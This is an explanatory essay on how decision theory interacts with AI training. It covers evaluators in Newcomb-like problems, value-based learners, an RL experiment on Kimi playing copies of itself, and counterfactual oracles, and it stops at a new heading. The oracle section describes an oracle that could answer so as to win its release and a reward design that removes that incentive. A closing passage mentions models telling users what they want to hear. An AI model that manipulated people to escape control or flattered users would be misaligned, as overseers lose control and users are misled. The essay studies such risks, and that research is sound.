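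Oesterheld uses the term more broadly, as a simple model of reinforcement learning in which the reward function acts as the evaluator. His evaluator may look at the results of an action before scoring it, while Christiano's looks only at the action itself. Oesterheld reports that Christiano considers this restriction crucial. The difference matters a great deal for Newcomb's problem.

### Two theories and four expressions

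In Oesterheld's model, the agent takes an act *a*. The evaluator sees the act and may make an observation *o* of the world. It knows everything the agent knows, and it may have extra information *x* about how to compute the reward, such as human values that nobody can express in a form the agent's program can use. *H* is the history of the environment, including what happens after the act, and *U* is the designer's utility function over histories.

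The evaluator sets the reward *r* to the expected value of *U*. It can compute this in the ordinary way, by conditioning on the act, or in the causal way, by treating the act as set from outside:

$$\text{EDT evaluator: } r=\mathbb{E}[U(H)\mid a,o,x]\qquad\text{CDT evaluator: } r=\mathbb{E}[U(H)\mid do(a),o,x]$$

The agent doesn't know in advance exactly what reward it will get, so it maximises an expected value too. If *R* is the uncertain reward, the agent can also use either formula:

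$$\text{EDT agent: } \mathbb{E}[R\mid a]\qquad\text{CDT agent: } \mathbb{E}[R\mid do(a)]$$

The evaluator's expressions are about *U*, which the designer cares about, while the agent's are about its reward, *R*. An agent could therefore reason causally about its reward while the evaluator reasons evidentially about the world, or the other way round.

### Newcomb's problem with and without a look at the money

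In this example, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual boxes and a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. The designer's utility equals the number of dollars received, and before the agent acts, everyone thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

In one version, the evaluator eventually counts the money. If it counts $1,001,000, the score is 1,001,000 on either formula, because once the evaluator knows the total, the agent's act doesn't change its estimate. The agent is therefore rewarded for the actual money, and its choice depends on its own decision theory. A CDT agent expects 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so it takes both. An EDT agent expects 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, so it takes one.

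In the other version, somebody secretly invests the money in whatever the designer values, and the evaluator sees only which boxes the agent took, not how much money was in them. An EDT evaluator treats the act as evidence about the prediction, so it gives a reward of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a CDT agent then takes one box, because doing so causes a higher reward, though the agent still believes it can't affect what is in the box.

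A CDT evaluator doesn't treat the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction. It scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000, so even an EDT agent takes both. Taking both is still evidence that the agent will get less money, but this agent chooses based on the score.

| What the evaluator sees | Agent | Evaluator | Expected score, one box | Expected score, both boxes | Agent takes |
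|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT | EDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both |
| The money | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both |
| The money | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | One |
| The money | EDT | CDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | One |
| Only the act | CDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | One |
| Only the act | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both |
| Only the act | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | One |
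| Only the act | EDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both |

The agent's theory settles the first four rows, and the evaluator's theory settles the last four. Oesterheld proves this for Newcomb-like problems in general.

The rows in which a CDT agent takes both boxes for the money assume it is sure it's the real agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulation inside the predictor. If it is a simulation, its choice causes the prediction, so it may have a causal reason to take one box.

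### Why the proof works

The proof relies on the law of total expectation. Under this law, your current estimate of something must equal the average of the estimates you expect to have after learning more. If you expected new evidence to raise your estimate on average, your current estimate would be too low.

For example, an EDT agent that is about to take one box expects $900,000. It knows that the evaluator will later count either $1,000,000 or nothing, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average of those two scores is 900,000, which is what the agent expected the money to be. In symbols, with capitals for what the agent doesn't know yet,

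$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(H)\mid a,O,X]\;\big|\;a\,\big]=\mathbb{E}[U(H)\mid a]$$

So an EDT agent with an EDT evaluator maximises *U* as EDT recommends. If a CDT evaluator has counted the money, its formula gives the same number as the EDT evaluator's, so it can replace the EDT evaluator and the rest of the proof still holds. The law also holds for a CDT agent, because setting the act from outside still leaves an ordinary probability distribution.

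When the evaluator sees only the act, the proof for the CDT agent takes a different route. The prediction can't influence the score except by way of the act, because the evaluator never learns anything about the boxes. The act therefore carries no evidence about the score beyond its causal effect, and

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid do(a)]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]$$

CDT and EDT agents face the same calculation, and only the evaluator's formula can make a difference.

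In the proof, "seeing the money" means that the evaluator observes so much that learning the act would change neither its ordinary estimate of *U* nor its causal one. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the predictor is right 50.05 per cent of the time and the evaluator has seen nothing. The ordinary estimate is 500,500 for either act, so learning the act doesn't change it. But learning the act does change the causal estimate, because taking both boxes still causes the agent to have $1,000 more.

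The law applies only to expected values. Oesterheld notes that this makes the result hard to extend to an agent or evaluator whose decision theory doesn't compute some form of expected utility.

### An accurate score or a useful one

A CDT evaluator who sees only the act must choose between scoring it accurately and encouraging the act she thinks is right. If an agent has taken both boxes, she believes, as an EDT evaluator would, that it probably got $1,000, because the two theories disagree about how to choose but not about what to believe afterwards. Her most accurate score is therefore the same as the EDT evaluator's, 101,000. But if she gives accurate scores, a reward-maximising agent will take one box, which she thinks is a mistake.

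To get the agent to take both boxes, the evaluator has to give scores that she knows are wrong. She gives two-boxing agents 501,000 when they average 101,000, and one-boxing agents 500,000 when they average 900,000, so each score is off by 400,000. Oesterheld thinks she might well do this, since her main purpose is to get the agent to choose correctly. His label "CDT evaluator" therefore refers to the formula she uses to calculate the reward, not to her philosophical opinions.

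The conflict is less serious if she fixes the scoring rule before the predictor studies the agent. If she sets the scores at 900,000 and 101,000, the agent becomes a one-boxer, the predictor probably foresees this, and the box is probably full. Because her rule causally affects the prediction, CDT itself recommends giving the accurate scores. MacDermott and colleagues reach a matching conclusion about agents. They find that a causal theorist who evaluates the agent's whole decision rule, instead of its act, recommends taking one box. Oesterheld also notes that CDT and EDT both recommend changing oneself to follow a slightly different theory, so even someone convinced of CDT might not want to give it to an AI. The conflict remains only for predictions already made when she chooses the rule.

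An EDT evaluator with a CDT agent may do better by not looking at the payoff. If she counts the money, her agent takes both boxes and averages $101,000. If she commits to scoring the act alone, it takes one box and averages $900,000. Counting the money would make each score more accurate, but the agent's decision theory would then determine the choice instead of hers.

### Scoring before the results are in

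Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the evaluator to make the decision-theoretic judgements must have it assign rewards before it makes new observations of the world. He credits Christiano with saying in 2014, without a proof, that the agent would follow the evaluator's decision theory in this case.

Rewards based on the evaluator's estimate are less accurate than rewards based on the actual payoff. An EDT evaluator gives every one-boxer a reward of 900,000, though none of them ever has $900,000, and Oesterheld expects that less accurate rewards may slow down the agent's learning. The rewards may also be wrong on average, because they depend on the evaluator's factual beliefs as well as her decision theory. If she believed that the predictor was right only half the time, she would give a reward of 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, and the agent would take both even though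 she follows EDT. If she never looks at the money, she may never discover her mistake.

The evaluator doesn't have to know everything, though. In Christiano's example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The evaluator only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows, to give the AI the right incentive. Oesterheld's assumption that the evaluator knows everything the agent knows serves the same purpose.

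That assumption often fails in practice. Suppose the agent peeks and sees that the opaque box is full. CDT and EDT now agree that it should take both boxes. But an EDT evaluator who doesn't know about the peek still gives a reward of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box and forgoes $1,000, which neither theory would recommend given what the agent knows.

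MONA, which trains an agent on its evaluator's forecasts, is a partial example of scoring an act before its results are known. Its approval score depends only on the act, but its immediate reward may depend on what the evaluator observes, so MONA falls somewhere between Oesterheld's two cases.

### Occasional checks

Oesterheld proves his result only for evaluators that rely entirely on the act or entirely on the world, and says that real evaluators may draw on both. In that case, he recommends making sure that the agent and the evaluator follow the same decision theory.

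A simple mixture shows how easily the balance can tip. Suppose the evaluator counts the money with probability *s* and otherwise scores the act alone, and the agent can't tell beforehand which will happen. For an EDT agent with a CDT evaluator, one box gives the higher expected score when

$$799{,}000\,s>1{,}000\,(1-s),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad s>\frac{1}{800}$$

The evaluator wants the agent to take both boxes, and it would do so if she never checked any cases. If she checks more than one case in 800, the agent takes one box.

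In the opposite pairing, a CDT agent with an EDT evaluator takes one box unless the evaluator counts the money more than 799 times in 800. In both cases, the evidential difference between the acts is $799,000 and the causal difference is only $1,000, so the party using EDT determines the choice unless its theory applies very rarely. Other payoffs would change this balance. The example also leaves out evaluators who always see the money imperfectly, which is probably the more common case.

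### Where does an evaluator's theory come from?

An evaluator is often a trained model, and its developers may not have chosen a decision theory for it. In a comment on *language models can be utility maximising agents*, a reader considers a model trained to predict utility from the actions it has observed. If some procedure then picks the action with the highest prediction, the reader thinks the result is Oesterheld's case of an EDT evaluator that scores the act. The model has learned an ordinary conditional expectation, which is what EDT uses to value an action.

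Different training data could change this. MacDermott and colleagues point out that EDT's estimates only require watching similar agents choose and recording what they get. CDT's estimates require something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns the acts and the predictor can do no better than chance at foreseeing them. A model trained the same way on the results of such a trial would learn to score taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one. Engineers could therefore choose between EDT and CDT without realising it when they choose a dataset.

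Christiano reports an objection from Yudkowsky in a comment on Arbital. A model trained to predict human approval might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but use its own notions of utility and of what would happen otherwise. It might then approve of something irreversible that no person would accept. Oesterheld thinks CDT and EDT probably recommend the same act in most situations, so ordinary examples of approval would do little to correct a model that had learned the wrong one.

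Christiano is less worried about bad decision theory in the agent's internal reasoning about which act will score well. He expects such errors to be mostly harmless, because a bad act would still get a low score. One possible exception, which he doesn't take very seriously, is that someone might extort the part of an AI that manages its memory by running many copies of that part in settings that reward it for forgetting a critical fact. This would be a Newcomb-like problem that the evaluator never sees.

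### Copies and policies

Suppose an agent and an exact copy of it each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An EDT evaluator who sees only the act gives a reward of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If a CDT evaluator thinks the copy will cooperate with probability *q*, she gives a reward of 2*q* for cooperating and 1 + 2*q* for defecting, so defecting always earns 1 more.

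Strictly speaking, Oesterheld's proof doesn't cover this case, in which two copies make the same choice because they run the same program. Their choices would still match even if you already knew everything in the causal diagram that connects them, and standard causal diagrams can't represent this kind of link. One remedy is to add a node for the shared program's output and treat it as a cause of both choices. Oesterheld says his results carry over directly to this version. Another remedy is to allow non-causal links in the diagram. This would require a new definition of CDT and a new proof, though he expects the same result.

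The added node would also let an evaluator use FDT and ask what would happen if the program produced a different output everywhere. In the game above, she would give cooperation a score of 2 and defection a score of 1, as the EDT evaluator does. She might have trouble calculating scores in more complicated cases because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows how to determine the effects of changing a program's output everywhere, even in principle.

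The model also covers only a single decision. Oesterheld allows this to be a choice of policy for a series of situations, but scoring a policy can give a different result from scoring each act. MacDermott and colleagues work through the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent whose policy on seeing the million is to take both boxes earns $11,000 on average, while one whose policy is to leave the $1,000 behind earns $990,010. An evaluator who scored policies in advance would strongly favour leaving the $1,000, but one who scored the act after the agent had seen the million would pay $1,000 more for taking both.

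Oesterheld assumes that the agent has learned a model of the world and that its designers know whether the agent follows CDT or EDT. He leaves open which theory, if either, describes the agents that reinforcement learning produces. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study this question for algorithms that learn the value of each action from experience.

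## Which decision theory does training on reward produce?

The simplest of these algorithms repeats whichever act has earned the highest average reward so far. An agent using it could play Newcomb's problem many times and track its average winnings from taking one box and from taking both. If the predictor foresees each choice with 90 per cent accuracy, the averages approach $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so the agent learns to take one box.

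Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that this procedure, often called the law of effect, leads to EDT. He admits that the proof is trivial. The average reward that has followed an act estimates 𝔼[*R* | *a*], the quantity EDT maximises. The agent doesn't need to know what it would have won by choosing differently, and it couldn't learn this from any amount of experience.

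### Does the predictor foresee the act or the policy?

The averages come out that way only if the prediction varies with the act itself. Suppose instead that the agent picks at random, taking one box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* but can't foresee individual choices, so it fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The expected winnings are then

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p\qquad\qquad\text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$$

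For any fixed *p*, the rounds in which the agent takes both boxes pay $1,000 more on average. An agent that compares the average payoffs of its actions will therefore take both boxes more often, which lowers *p*. Its average payoff over all rounds is 1,000 + 999,000*p* dollars, so as it learns, its income falls from nearly $1,000,000 a round to about $1,000.

Old records can hide this for a while. Suppose the agent played 1,000 rounds with *p* at 0.9 and then 1,000 with *p* at 0.1. Most of its one-boxing happened while the box was usually full, so over both periods one-boxing averages $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. An agent that pooled these records would go back to one-boxing. After enough rounds of that, the newer records would outweigh the old ones, and its occasional two-boxing would again look $1,000 better.

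Bell and colleagues study the version in which the predictor knows the policy. They think it is the more realistic one for AI, because a program can choose with pseudo-random numbers while anyone who has its code can work out or estimate the probabilities. (A predictor that also had the seed of the random number generator could foresee the act, which brings back the first version.)

They give self-driving cars as a practical example. If a car chose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, careful driving would probably turn out better. But once other drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they cut the cars off and refuse to give way, as drivers have reportedly done. Careful driving is then like taking both boxes, because it may be the better act on any given day, but being known for it leaves the car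 worse off.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment in which simple, unmodified RL agents learned the act with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma. It contrasts this with what causal decision theory would recommend. The result is the opposite of Bell and colleagues', but the two don't really conflict, because what a learner does in a simulated Newcomb's problem depends on how the programmer wrote the predictor.

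### Ratifiable policies

A value-based learner keeps an estimate, for each action, of the reward it can expect after taking that action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and it occasionally tries others. Write *q*<sub>π</sub>(*a*) for the true expected reward of action *a* while the agent follows policy π. The policy is ratifiable if

$$\pi(a)>0\ \Longrightarrow\ q_\pi(a)=\max_{a'}q_\pi(a')$$

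A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes is a best action, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, assuming that the learner's value estimates become accurate and that it ends up nearly always taking the action it rates highest. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning learn accurate estimates in these problems if they keep trying every action and reduce their learning rate suitably.

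Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent that follows this policy would get $1,000 more by taking both. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of the problem, so the learner can't settle on the policy that would earn it the most.

The result depends on the agent continuing to explore. If it stops trying two-boxing, it may never discover the extra $1,000. Without enough exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions the agent takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one that always one-boxes.

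A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent that draws its moves from the agent's own policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, since switching to A against an opponent who plays B earns nothing. Choosing A with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, because both moves then have the same expected reward of 2/3. This is less than either of the other two policies earns.

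Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it only establishes where learning can stop, and in some problems learning never stops.

### A learner that never settles

In Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and you die if you are there. Death has already chosen the city by predicting your policy. In Bell and colleagues' version, survival is worth 10, and Death goes to each city with the same probability that you do. If you stay in Damascus with probability *p*, staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 10*p*. These are equal only when *p* is one half, so flipping a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average value of 5.

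An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action it rates higher with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, its experience would be as follows.

| Current favourite | Average reward for staying | Average reward for fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in Damascus | 1 | 9 |
| Fleeing to Aleppo | 9 | 1 |

Whichever city the agent favours, the other looks far better, so its estimates eventually cross and it switches favourites, and then the same thing happens in reverse. It earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 on average, while choosing by coin flip would have earned it 5. Reducing exploration lowers the average further, to about 0.2 at an ε of 0.01. The agent can't learn to flip a coin because an epsilon-greedy policy always has a favourite.

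A softmax learner avoids that problem because the probability that it chooses an action rises smoothly with the action's estimated value, so it can choose both actions equally often. A temperature setting controls how strongly it prefers the better action. Bell and colleagues simulated a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found that policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

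But softmax learners can fail too. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and a softmax learner that gets close to it learns, on average, to move away. They prove that this learner almost surely never converges. A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses your own probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In simulations, epsilon-greedy learners cycled through the moves, with each cycle longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither epsilon-greedy nor softmax learners converge in this game. Even a learner that did converge to the even mixture would average −3, while an agent that always played rock would draw every time.

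### Comparing policies instead of acts

These failures come from giving values to acts while the environment responds to policies. An agent could give values to policies instead. For example, it might take one box every day for a year, then both boxes every day for a year, and compare the totals. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work usually had the learner give values to policies, and that this work found the learner ends up with whichever policy has the highest evidential expected utility.

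The same distinction appears within EDT when an agent has to act more than once. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) finds one natural way to extend CDT to a series of decisions and two ways to extend EDT. In the first extension of EDT, the agent treats only its next action as new evidence about the hidden state of the world. In the second, it treats its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats and also gives them headaches, and an agent plans to stroke a kitten tomorrow. If the agent treats its whole policy as evidence, it counts this plan as a sign that it has the parasite, and so expects a headache today. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence doesn't draw this conclusion from tomorrow's stroking.

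*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small agent that compares policies directly. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, is a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe the world. When such an agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value.

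In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy and predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average winnings are

$$10\left[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\right]+(1-p)$$

which rise with *p* whenever 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, as it should. But it had nothing to learn, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The pessimism doesn't seem to matter here either. Any agent that worked out the expected winnings of each policy from the same information would make the same choice.

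Aryal and colleagues tested learning separately, in a problem without a predictor. The agent repeatedly chose between two options, and in some worlds the option that gave a reward more often also carried a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss, compared with a fully informed agent, was 9.6. An ordinary Bayesian agent that thought only 1 per cent were risky lost about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do worse when 99 per cent of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this. It then lost 39.6, and the Bayesian agent lost 0.4. Nobody has yet shown that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to one-box from experience.

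### Kimi against its copies

Bell and colleagues' theorems are about learners that keep action values, so they don't cover the policy-gradient methods that companies use on language models. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The researchers trained it on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of Kimi with the same weights and prompt.

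| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | 2 | 0 |

The entries are Kimi's points. For each prompt, Kimi produced 16 answers, and each answer's score was its average result against the other 15. Training then reinforced each answer by the difference between its score and the group's average.

Suppose a share *c* of a large group cooperates. A cooperator gets 1 from each cooperator and −1 from each defector, and a defector gets 2 and 0, so

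$$\text{cooperators: } c-(1-c)=2c-1\qquad\qquad\text{defectors: } 2c$$

$$\text{group average: } c(2c-1)+(1-c)\,2c=c$$

When a share *c* of the group cooperates, cooperators score 1 − *c* below the group's average and defectors score *c* above it. If 90 per cent cooperate, for example, cooperators score 0.8, defectors 1.8 and the group averages 0.9. Training therefore favours defection at every value of *c* between 0 and 1, although the group does best when everyone cooperates. In a group of 16, the gap between defectors' and cooperators' scores is slightly larger than 1, because no answer plays against itself and so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does.

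Subtracting the average doesn't cause the problem, because defectors already score a point more than cooperators before the subtraction. The subtraction only makes training less noisy.

The problem is what the update leaves out. Let θ be Kimi's log-odds of cooperating, so that a small increase in θ raises *c* at the rate *c*(1 − *c*). Since the group average is simply *c*, the true effect of θ on the average score is

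$$\frac{d(\text{average})}{d\theta}=\underbrace{c(1-c)\left[(2c-1)-2c\right]}_{\text{Kimi's own act}}+\underbrace{2c(1-c)}_{\text{the copies' acts}}=c(1-c)$$

A standard policy-gradient method uses only the first part, which equals −*c*(1 − *c*). It treats the reward for each act as given, so it leaves out the effect of the same weights on what the copies do. A similar omission keeps ordinary RL from directly altering activations to fool a probe, but here the omission reverses the direction of training.

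The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem when the predictor knows the model's probabilities. The answers in a group come from the same weights and share the same *p*, so those that take both boxes score higher.

Other training schemes could favour cooperation. If each player's reward were the pair's total, a cooperator would score 1 + *c* and a defector *c*. Commenters also suggested evolutionary methods, which make many slightly different versions of a model and keep the most successful. If each version plays against its own copies, the more cooperative versions may win. This is the same comparison as the one between the agent's two periods of Newcomb's problem, but between versions instead of periods.

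### Has the trained agent adopted CDT?

It is tempting to say that a learner which defects against its copy has adopted CDT. But an EDT agent may defect too, depending on what it knows about itself. If it is sure that it and its copy will do the same thing, it expects 1 point for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Suppose instead that it considers every value of its own cooperation rate *c* equally likely, and that the two choices are independent once *c* is fixed. If it cooperates, its estimate of *c* rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if it defects, the estimate falls to 1/3. Then

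$$\text{cooperate: } 2\times\tfrac23-1=\tfrac13\qquad\qquad\text{defect: } 2\times\tfrac13=\tfrac23$$

and EDT recommends defecting. An agent that knew its own *c* exactly would learn nothing from its act, and would defect by a full point. The researchers work out the general rule for this game, which is that EDT recommends cooperating only if uncertainty about *c* accounts for more than half of the variance in the act.

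So we can't tell from defection alone whether a model reasons causally or reasons evidentially with good knowledge of its own habits. Commenters on the experiment disagreed about which description fits policy-gradient training, though they partly agreed that the dispute was about words. The model's written reasoning and its statements about decision theory elsewhere can help distinguish the two kinds of reasoning.

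The researchers used 32 prompts with varied stories, such as two boats fishing one lake or two ministries setting their arms budgets. In another, each instance wrote a haiku and a checker looked only for a mention of a river. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game. Some prompts gave a reward of 10 instead of 2 for defecting alone. In those, always cooperating isn't the best shared policy. If a fraction *c* of instances cooperate, the average reward is 9*c* − 8*c*², which peaks at *c* = 9/16, but training still pushes *c* towards zero.

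Training took 70 steps to converge. In a prompt about two market stalls, Kimi could hold its price or slash it. At steps 1 and 35, it reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice, and it held its price. At step 70, it still noticed that the other vendor was the same model, but inferred from this that both would see that slashing was better whatever the other did, so it slashed its price.

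### What Kimi said afterwards

The researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. The trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT. Before training, when Kimi favored a theory other than CDT, it was usually FDT or a related theory, not EDT itself.

They also used DTBench, a benchmark of reasoning about decision theory that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. One part has questions with right answers, and the trained Kimi got just under 90 per cent of them. The other part has 130 questions about attitudes, and classifies each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 the other way.

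The researchers conclude that the change extends to abstract questions. The open question supports this well, but the benchmark supports it less than the total suggests. Of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT, 21 were about particular situations involving predictors, copies or several players, for example, and only 3 were about abstract questions. The only 2 answers that moved towards EDT were also about abstract questions. Several of the training prompts also told Kimi that its choice had no direct causal effect on its copy's choice, which may have made causal arguments easier to reinforce than a plainer description of the game would have.

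Kimi's answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 after. When asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where most users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of the forum led it to return to the arguments for cooperation and accept them.

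### Do stated views predict choices?

Other current models state very different views from the trained Kimi's. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* similarly found that models agree on taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem, which are also FDT's answers. Philosophers are much more divided. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21 per cent one-boxing.

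The models may have found good arguments for these positions, but *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* also suggests that human raters may have rewarded the positions for sounding thoughtful and cooperative. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suggested another explanation: models say what they expect the user to want to hear, and people who bring up a topic as niche as FDT are usually fans of it.

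In the Kimi experiment, choices and stated views changed in the same direction, which is some evidence that they are connected, but the choices changed much more. Even after Kimi's play had converged, roughly two thirds of the benchmark answers that had agreed only with EDT had not switched to CDT. Anyone who judged the trained model by its answers alone would probably underestimate how often it defects.

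The attitudes models report also seem to be moving against what RL theory would suggest. Stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to CDT, although companies train them with more and more RL. One commenter thought that either this training doesn't encourage causal choices or the models' statements no longer match their behaviour. Someone who helped develop DTBench had a simpler explanation: companies haven't yet done much of the kind of multi-agent training that would matter. Testing what frontier models choose when points are at stake, not just what they say, could help decide between these explanations.

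### Would the effect survive ordinary training?

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed a very simple environment so that the effect would be easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that a company would train a released model on games that so closely mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more ordinary multi-agent tasks, the pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker and noisier, and later training might easily override it.

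The result is still worth taking seriously, because training on only about 36,000 answers to 32 prompts, a tiny amount compared with a company's training, changed what Kimi said about philosophy. Models that pursue reward may be especially susceptible. The researchers cite Alex Mallen's argument that such models are likely to behave as CDT recommends well beyond the environments they were trained in.

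Nobody has yet put the trained Kimi through normal further training and measured its views again. The researchers suggest that one team look for a more realistic way to produce the effect while another tries to prevent it, for instance by changing how the training prompts describe the rewarded behaviour.

Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent the behaviour itself, since copies of a model that undercut each other are bad at sharing work. Rewarding the team's total would probably fix that. It might also make models more sympathetic to EDT or FDT, through the same process that led Kimi towards CDT. But a model could learn to cooperate with its copies because its developer wants it to, and still reason causally about everyone else. One commenter expects commercial incentives to produce only this limited cooperation. Oesterheld showed that the evaluator's own decision theory also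 matters when it scores acts without seeing their results.

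## How should an agent reason about reward that is counterfactual, simulated or assigned later?

The evaluators described so far score an act soon after it happens, in the world where the agent acted. But a designer can score an act only if some random event occurs, or revise the score a year later. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may not know who is scoring it. In all these cases, the agent must act on a guess about its reward that it can't check beforehand.

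### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change what happens. Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this year and prints the answer. The bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the paper prints "it will survive", but if the paper prints "it will fail", depositors withdraw their money and the bank is certain to fail. If the oracle gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is 0.9 for "survive" and 1 for "fail". An oracle that maximizes expected reward therefore answers "fail" and causes the bank to fail.

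Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. Usually the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends, and only then do people read its answer. Occasionally a random event, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. If *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is the scoring rule, the reward is

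$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, "fail" now earns 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 on average and "survive" earns 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Saying "fail" could still ruin the bank, but the oracle would earn nothing for it.

For numerical questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to a forecast equal to the true expected value. Minus the squared error is one such rule. They prove that the oracle's best answer is then 𝔼[*F* | *E*], the value it expects if nobody reads its answer. The proof works because an unread answer can't affect *F*.

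They also assume that some answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that the oracle would value its release above everything else. With the new reward, the oracle gains nothing by giving that answer, because its episode is over before anybody reads it. This guarantee holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer and cares only about reward in the current episode.

The oracle learns only from erasures, so at a 1 per cent erasure rate, 10,000 questions give it about 100 scored answers. Raising the rate to 50 per cent would give it more, but the designers could then read only half the answers. They also have to find the true result themselves whenever an answer is erased. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, the oracle has a reason to answer well only if they would actually test the treatment after an erasure.

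The answers may also be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was public, the company made 70 per cent of the profit it would have made if nobody had seen the prediction, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a public prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero for predictions nobody saw, but its public predictions were too low by 30 per cent of the profit the company would have made without them. Such an oracle is most useful for questions where publishing the answer changes little.

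Armstrong (2019) says in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a program which simply predicts the next item in a sequence can also make counterfactual predictions. The design therefore doesn't depend on an agent that maximises reward.

### Making an agent indifferent

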